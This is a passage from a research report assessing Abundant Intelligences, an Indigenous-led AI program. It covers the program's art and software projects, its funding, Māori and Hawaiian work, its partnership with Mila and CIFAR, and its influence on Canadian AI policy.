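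*Cosmologyscape*, a public art project by Kite and the artist Alisha B. Wormsley, has the clearest working AI component of any project connected with a pod. The public submits dreams, which algorithms translate into quilting patterns made from 26 Black and Lakȟóta symbols. Another machine learning tool turns dreams into shapes for sculptural benches. By March 2026 the project also included nine very large beaded silk quilts. The artists have not publicly explained how they trained the tools or whether dreamers recognize their dreams in the results.

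*Cosmologyscape* dates from 2024 and is connected with Creative Time, a public-art organization that commissioned Kite and Wormsley. In July 2025, Bard College announced that the Wagner Foundation, a Massachusetts philanthropy, had given the center $93,000 to continue the project, beginning with an exhibition in January 2026. Neither the announcement nor the magazine names Abundant Intelligences as a funder, so the project is at best a result the program shares with others.

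### Did Bard receive all of its federal grant?

In 2024, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, awarded Bard $500,000 to establish the center as one of five new research centers on AI. This is the center's largest known grant.

Bard probably did not receive all of the award. The American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026) reproduces a court exhibit listing grants that the NEH planned to cancel, with an action date of April 1, 2025. The University of Oklahoma's student newspaper, OU Daily, reports that funding for an AI center there ended the next day. The most direct evidence comes from Candice Hopkins, who runs the Forge Project, a Native-led arts organization that partners with the Bard center. She told Benallie, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, that artist-led research centers at Bard had "completely lost all of their federal support"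 after the award.

Hopkins did not name the centers, but Wiháŋble S’a fits her description and was almost certainly one of them. The center did receive some money, which it used to buy its EEG machine, but the amount is unclear. Lawsuits over the cancellations were still under way in March 2026, so Bard may have recovered some of the rest. The center still describes itself as an NEH research center as well as a pod, but this does not show that the NEH is still paying it.

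### The Hawaiian soil tool

The Hawaiian pod's soil-health tool, which would combine Hawaiian and Western knowledge, still seems to be only a plan. The pod's members discussed AI and land management with Māori communities in November 2024, but they have apparently published no progress report, prototype or test since.

Readers can easily confuse this tool with other work, some of which happens in the same lab. Hawaii Business' *High Tech Meets Hawaiian Tradition* describes the Indigenous Data Hub, where students and community groups map a rare plant, the ʻewahinahina, in the coral sinkholes that Hawaiians once farmed. They enter images and observations into software called Napuʻukilolima and view them on an interactive table. The community helps decide how to collect and share the data. The hub's co-founder Kamuela Enos belongs to Abundant Intelligences, but the hub shouldn't be credited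 to the program because its money comes from the US National Science Foundation and Change Hawaiʻi, a university initiative.

The public record for the 2025 paper *Mid‐infrared spectroscopy and machine learning improve accessibility of Hawaiʻi soil health assessment* lists the National Science Foundation as sponsor and does not mention the program. The researchers used 634 soil spectra (measurements of how samples interact with infrared light) to train models as a substitute for slow laboratory tests. The models identified the type of minerals in a sample with 94.5% accuracy and a history of intensive land use with 91.4%. Their organic carbon estimates agreed with laboratory results at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

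This research could supply the Western half of the pod's tool, since it makes soil measurements quicker and cheaper. The Hawaiian half also has a precedent. Hawaii Business' *New Soil Lab Helps Rejuvenate the ʻĀina* profiles Makaliʻi Metrics, a company that interprets soil tests using old newspapers, elders' knowledge and traditional histories of the land. There is no sign that the program was involved. The pod would need to show that its AI system gives better advice than a person doing the same work.

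### Māori deliberations and research

The Aotearoa Pod has focused much of its documented work on wānanga, which are Māori gatherings for learning and deliberation. Its biggest event was the program's second annual meeting, held in November 2024, which was the first in person. Sixty people spent about ten days travelling from Waitangi in the far north to Bluff in the far south, stopping at marae (communal meeting places), a Māori university in Whakatāne and a design studio in Wellington.

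At Waipapa marae, about 90 people attended panels on whether to use AI at all, the ethics of using it for storytelling, and managing land with it. Seventy people took part in a future imaginaries workshop at Waitangi, and 20 at another in Wellington used art, writing and digital tools to express possible futures. Adding these figures would count many people several times, because the visiting team went from one event to the next. The counts are also approximate. Whaanga and colleagues record 100 people at the Whakatāne panels, whereas Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi's *Integrating AI with indigenous knowledge* puts attendance at around 50.

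The panelists in Whakatāne asked how to avoid recreating social inequities in AI and how to ensure respect for a person's digital likeness. They gave general answers, such as working collectively and teaching Indigenous people to create with AI rather than consume it passively. These aims are reasonable but not yet specific enough to build software from. Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi lists this event on its project page as its only activity for the program.

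Tiriana Anderson, who works with Whaanga, spoke about AI at six poukai, gatherings of the Māori King movement, in March 2024. Five of the gatherings drew more than 500 people each. Whaanga and colleagues list these talks among the combined outputs of several projects, so it is unclear whether Abundant Intelligences paid for them.

New Zealand's most developed prototypes in this area came from Ātea, a project that predates Abundant Intelligences. Whaanga helped lead it, and the country's National Science Challenges funded it. The team built a virtual version of the meeting house at Te Rau Aroha marae, where people in different cities could meet and hear recorded stories. During user testing, some people felt uncomfortable when they noticed that their avatars were wearing shoes in the house. Community testing can find problems like this that a technical benchmark would miss.

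Petera Hudson's doctorate also came from this network. For *Whānau identification of mātauranga and tikanga Māori* (2024), Hudson worked with his own extended family from the Whakatōhea people to find out which Māori knowledge and customs should inform AI. The family identified 21 elements through online wānanga, meetings, interviews and observation, and he grouped them into five factors. The resulting Nukutere model is conceptual. It is meant to guide a culturally sensitive algorithm, which Hudson does not appear to have built.

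Whaanga was Hudson's chief supervisor, but the separate Tikanga in Technology project funded the thesis. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Breaking the Wall of Western-dominated AI* adds that Hudson had been an intern with Ātea and was working with the IP AI group. He is now a research fellow at Massey, according to Eastern Bay App's *PhD blends Te Whakatōhea knowledge with technology*. The program can't be credited with training him, though he may well contribute to its later results.

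Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi offered NZ$30,000 to one doctoral student in 2026 through the *Abundant Intelligences Scholarship*, which the program presumably funds. Applicants had to be studying full-time, and their research had to include a significant amount of both AI and Māori knowledge or methods. The money goes first to tuition fees, and the student receives the rest. Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a leading scholar of Indigenous research methods and a member of the program, reviews the research.

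### The Haudenosaunee pod and the training figures

The Haudenosaunee pod has the thinnest public record. Jackson 2bears spoke on the storytelling panel at Waipapa. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year on infrastructure, staffing and policies, and that the pods in places such as Lethbridge and Western University had made about a dozen hires. The pod doesn't seem to have published a prototype or exhibited work as a group, and 2bears's own art would count only if the program supported it.

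Abundant Intelligences has apparently not published a total for the people it has trained. The reported cases are the students and interns in Lethbridge, the one scholarship place and a few students at Bard, including three MBA students who are studying the environmental costs of AI. Whaanga and colleagues described a yearly summer institute that would start in the program's third year, with teaching and space from Mila, but gave no enrolment target. Mila's own Pathfinders course is not counted here.

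### Art, software and plans

The table groups the main pieces of work by stage of development. "None found" in the last column means no published test or community evaluation was found.

| Work | State | AI component | Known funding | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethbridge artworks | Exhibited | None described | NFRF, SSHRC, Canada Foundation for Innovation | None found |
| Blackfoot virtual environments | Early software | None described | Same as above | None found |
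| *Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya* | Exhibited and performed | Unclear | Outside commission and sponsors | None found |
| *Cosmologyscape* | Public art with working software | Interprets dreams | Wagner Foundation | None found |
| EEG study of beadwork | Research in progress | Helps analyze recordings | NEH, for the machine | None found |
| Hawaiian soil tool | Plan | Intended | NFRF program | None found |
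| Nukutere model | Completed thesis | None built | Tikanga in Technology | Family helped develop it; no software to test |

The Elders' guidance in Lethbridge is a kind of community review, and it may be more demanding than a questionnaire at the end of a project. But the pod has not published what they asked the artists to change, so other developers can't learn from the Elders' guidance.

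## Relations with Mila, CIFAR and Canadian AI policy

To influence AI beyond its own pods, the program needs allies in mainstream research, and the nearest are in Montreal.

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit that grew out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it, and Mila (2026) reports more than 1,500 members. It specializes in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, supports research in many disciplines. Since 2017 it has also led the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which is federally funded and supports Mila and two sister institutes, Amii in Edmonton and Vector in Toronto.

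### CIFAR and the 2019 workshops

CIFAR helped pay for the IP AI workshops that the program grew out of. CIFAR's *4 research teams selected with total funding of $270,000* (2018) lists Lewis and three colleagues among the winners of an international competition for workshops on AI and society. Each team could receive between C$50,000 and C$80,000. CIFAR didn't give a figure for Lewis's team, but even the maximum would be less than half a percent of the later NFRF grant.

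The team held both workshops in Honolulu, on March 1–2 and May 26–June 1, 2019 (CIFAR, *AI & Society Workshops*). The workshops' website, Indigenous AI, lists CIFAR's public policy director, Brent Barron, who had helped develop the national AI strategy, as a participant. CIFAR expected every winning team to write a publication for non-specialists, and *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) lists CIFAR as joint publisher. Davidson (2020) then promoted the paper on CIFAR's website, quoting Lewis's complaint that most guidelines for AI centre on humans. CIFAR, a central organization in Canadian AI policy, was therefore publicizing the program's ideas nearly three years before the federal grant.

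CIFAR's direct link with Abundant Intelligences seems to have ended with that paper. CIFAR is not on the program's list of partners, and the remaining connection is through Mila. For instance, Elissa Strome, who heads the national AI strategy at CIFAR, was on the schedule for the 2026 event that Mila and the program held together.

### Mila as a partner

Mila has been a formal partner since at least 2023, but neither side has said much about what the partnership involves. The most specific commitment was for Mila to provide space and teaching for the program's summer institute. The partner list also includes the Université de Montréal and UNIQUE, a Quebec research centre that combines neuroscience and AI.

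The program's best-documented individual link to Mila is Karim Jerbi, a computational neuroscientist at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of the institute. When the New Frontiers in Research Fund presented the program in 2023, Jerbi made the case for it from the perspective of the AI field. His specialty is close to the "socio-neuro AI" on the program's technical agenda, which makes him a natural collaborator, but it is somewhat removed from the deep-learning research Mila is known for.

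### The Indigenous AI Gatherings

The most visible product of the partnership is a public conference, the Indigenous AI Gathering, which Mila first hosted on July 15 and 16, 2025. *Imagining Indigenous AI futures in Montreal* (Animikii News River, 2025), a newsletter from the Indigenous technology company Animikii, lists Abundant Intelligences as one of three supporting organizations, along with Indspire, an Indigenous education charity, and IVADO, a Quebec institute for digital research.

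The program contributed substantially to the event's content. The schedule lists Lewis as giving closing reflections on both days (Mila, 2025). Jackson 2bears, under the name Jackson Leween, spoke on a panel that tried to define Indigenous AI and moderated another on ethics, whose speakers included Petera Hudson. Te Hiku Media, a program partner, provided a keynote speaker.

For the second edition, on July 16 and 17, 2026, the program moved up to co-host. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers, over 230 people in the room and over 600 watching online. Mila sums up the discussions under three themes:

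- how AI affects people's relations with one another, their lands and future generations
- data sovereignty, including the need for infrastructure that Indigenous people own
- the duty to protect and revitalize Indigenous cultures and languages, and whether AI can help

The first theme is close to the program's relational view, while almost everyone in Indigenous technology shares the other two. The geneticist Krystal Tsosie, who is Diné (Navajo), illustrated the second in her keynote. According to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, she described companies that use Indigenous communities' data to develop health products those communities then can't obtain or afford. She wanted samples and data to stay on ancestral lands and community members to set the research questions.

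The draft schedule from Mila (2026) lists 2bears on a panel called "Mapping Abundance", to be moderated by Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director. Lewis is not on the schedule. Outsiders may still see the event mainly as Mila's. BetaKit corrected its story a week later to make clear that Abundant Intelligences had co-organized the event.

### Pathfinders is Mila's course

The prototypes pitched at the opening of the 2026 Gathering came from Indigenous Pathfinders in AI and belong to Mila and the participants, not to Abundant Intelligences. Mila runs the course with Indspire for First Nations, Inuit and Métis participants and held the first edition in the summer of 2024 (Mila, 2025). Digital Supercluster's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2025) also lists CIFAR as a collaborator and describes the need for the course: Indigenous people make up 5% of Canada's population but 1% of its technology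 workforce.

The McConnell Foundation is paying part of the course's cost, giving C$325,000 between 2026 and 2028. Some of the money is for travel, lodging and stipends, so that people can take part full-time. The foundation notes that the course has an all-Indigenous team and Indigenous governance.

Mila's *The second cohort of Indigenous Pathfinders* (2025) reports that 21 participants produced eight prototypes in 2025. The winner was Buffalo in Motion, a proposal to use patterns in data to guide rotational grazing and help restore buffalo herds. The 2026 course lasted seven weeks, and Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) names 19 people in six teams. The jury chose two winning teams, which will develop their projects further during a residency at Mila.

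One of them, LandLens, combines satellite images, environmental data and maps so that an Indigenous nation can judge a proposed development against the cumulative effects of earlier ones. A nation considering a new mine, for example, might want to know what decades of roads and logging have already done to the same watershed. Government reviewers often assess projects one at a time, so LandLens could be valuable even with fairly simple AI.

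The other winner, SAI Cheese for Health, gives personal advice on dental care through an AI assistant and stores health data locally. Tooth decay affects 85% of Inuit children aged three to five, but bad advice could delay treatment, and Mila describes no clinical tests. The jury judged pitches after only seven weeks of work, so its verdict is a reason to continue both projects but doesn't show that they work.

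Of the other prototypes, visRecall is the most relevant to the program's own difficulties with turning knowledge into software. It teaches Nsyilxcn, the language of the Syilx Okanagan people, by pairing parts of words with images that the community selects. Its database has three levels of access, from sacred knowledge that never circulates to material open to anyone. A rule about who may see an image is much easier to encode than the image's meaning, so software may be able to enforce some Indigenous protocols long before it can represent the knowledge they protect.

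DataSov AI is a local system that lets a community ask questions about its own records without sending them to outside servers. Portage gives Indigenous educators AI teaching tools that draw on a community knowledge base, and Fieldnote turns social workers' rough notes into case files. The six projects mostly apply existing AI under different rules about who controls the data, and none seems to require a new theory of intelligence.

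### Did the program lead to the Advisory Circle?

On May 26, 2026, Mila and CIFAR launched the Indigenous AI Advisory Circle to advise CIFAR and the three national institutes on Indigenous participation in research, training, education and community work. Its members are to comment early on new programs and point out where the institutes need deeper engagement. Mila promises that their recommendations will "directly inform" what the institutes do, but does not say whether the Circle can stop a project or control a budget.

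The six members are:

- Natiea Vinson, chief executive of the First Nations Technology Council
- Jonathan Dewar, chief executive of the First Nations Information Governance Centre, which teaches the OCAP principles
- Jeff Ward, founder of Animikii
- Natasha Ita MacDonald, an Inuk specialist in language preservation
- Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow language activist and co-founder of First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a language program at Mila
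- George Lafond, a former tribal chief and treaty commissioner

This body and Abundant Intelligences have people in common, but that is not enough to credit the program with it. Running Wolf contributed to the 2020 position paper. She and Ward both spoke on the ethics panel that 2bears moderated in 2025. Five of the six, all except Vinson, were on the schedule for the 2026 Gathering.

That is weak evidence. The launch announcement does not mention the program or identify any of the six as a member. Mila already had an Indigenous initiatives team, and most of the members would qualify for such a body anyway because of the organizations they lead. The 2026 Gathering took place seven weeks after the launch, so it can't have been the cause. The older link through CIFAR is more plausible, since CIFAR had been working with Indigenous researchers on AI since 2018. But that work began with IP AI,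 more than four years before the program had its grant.

### Ministers in the room and policy on paper

Two federal ministers took part in the 2026 Gathering. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, gave opening remarks and accepted a braid of sweetgrass from Mick Elliott, a Mila fellow from the Okanese First Nation, who told him it came with "a great weight and a responsibility". Solomon acknowledged the "scar tissue" that the government's past misuse of data has left in Indigenous communities. He also said communities had no obligation to keep up with the speed of the silicon chip, a change of tone from his regular calls for Canada to adopt AI faster.

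In *An Indigenous AI framework* (2026), the BetaKit reporter Madison McLauchlan pointed out that the government had given no concrete details about how it would ensure Indigenous data sovereignty or weigh environmental priorities. Solomon mentioned that the Assembly of First Nations was preparing its own recommendations on AI, so more specific demands may follow.

His fellow minister Rebecca Chartrand joined a panel on AI in the Arctic. In *Shaping the Future of AI in the North*, Chartrand (2026) argues that Indigenous communities need a voice and agency in how AI develops. She names Abundant Intelligences as a partner in the event, but she lists two federal language programs and FLAIR as the work the government is building on. Her remarks amount to an endorsement of Indigenous-led AI in general, and of those three efforts in particular.

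Her list comes from *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal innovation department, ISED, released on June 4, six weeks before the Gathering. The strategy's section on Indigenous leadership has a single "key action", which is to "support and amplify" Indigenous-led initiatives and build on the same three programs. The department also suggests that Canada "can" develop shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data and support community language models and land-management tools. It does not name Abundant Intelligences.

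The strongest evidence of any influence comes from Maroussia Lévesque, a Harvard doctoral candidate and former federal policy analyst. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), she wrote that the strategy's pledge to support self-determination was something "Abundant Intelligences and other groups have called for". This places the program among the pledge's advocates, but doesn't show that officials took the idea from it. Lévesque's main point, which is correct, was that the Indigenous measures had no money attached. The next group of measures in the strategy includes C$50 million to help Canadian creators use AI.

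Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University and a member of the Alexis Nakota Sioux First Nation, went further in the same article, objecting that the government wants to build data centres for the sake of Canadian sovereignty without acknowledging that many will stand on treaty land. She also said the strategy contains no reference to Indigenous rights and sovereignty. That is a little too strong, given the pledge on self-determination, but the pledge covers how people build and use AI "in Indigenous contexts", which probably excludes a data centre on treaty land.

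The program's influence on policy outside Canada is less clear. New Zealand's government helps fund the program, but that does not show it has adopted the program's conclusions. The UN's expert body on Indigenous rights included data sovereignty in its 2026 recommendations, according to Animikii News River's *News spanning the theory to the practice of Indigenous Data Governance* (2026). Many groups have campaigned for this for years, so the recommendation alone is not evidence of the program's influence.

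### Working with the mainstream

Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that AI was arguably the first major technological revolution in the West that Indigenous peoples had the capacity to help shape fully. "We have an opportunity here to affect the trajectory," he said. That opportunity is a good reason for the program to work with Mila despite criticizing mainstream AI, because it can't redirect the field without reaching the people who work in it.

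Jerbi's reason was that systems that learn from more diverse perspectives and values would be "better and more robust". This is a milder claim than Lewis's, because a researcher could accept it and collect broader data while still treating intelligence, as is usual, as a property of a single agent. The two sides can therefore cooperate without settling whether AI's foundations are wrong, which probably makes the partnership easier but less likely to change those foundations.

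Mila's head of Indigenous partnerships, Lynnsey Chartrand, has since made a more commercial case. *Building Canada’s AI Advantage Through Indigenous Innovation* (Canavera and Chartrand, 2026) calls Indigenous communities Canada's "ultimate technical differentiator" and describes cognitive diversity as a "technical moat" that foreign competitors can't copy. The metaphor fits badly with the program's idea of abundance, since a moat keeps others out. The paper also recommends secure platforms hosted in Canada to prevent foreign extraction of data. Hosting data in Canada doesn't address the Canadian government's own record, which is one reason speakers at the Gathering wanted community-owned infrastructure.

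Abundant Intelligences works with Mila but has also criticized the government that helps fund them both. Within two weeks of the Gathering, which it co-hosted, the program published an essay by Robert Marinov, a Concordia doctoral student, on Solomon's presentation of the strategy. Animikii News River reports his argument that "AI for All" had started to sound like "Inequality for Most", and quotes his call for governments to move beyond "hollow lip-service". Others in the room were more positive. A week earlier, Animikii News River's *AI moves fast. Human hearts move slow* (2026) had praised the minister for coming to an Indigenous-led space to listen. The newsletter comes from the company of Jeff Ward, a member of the Advisory Circle.

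It is harder to tell whether the partnership has changed Mila's own research. Larochelle's place on the schedule suggests some interest from Mila's leadership. Mila's *How Indigenous Pathfinders in AI are Contributing to Transforming the Future* mentions that a participant, Kowen Woo, was to spend a summer as an intern in Mila researcher Sarath Chandar's lab. But Woo came through Mila's course, and a lab can take on an intern without changing its research questions. Better evidence would be a paper in which Mila researchers applied a method from one of the pods to a problem they were already studying and reported whether it helped.
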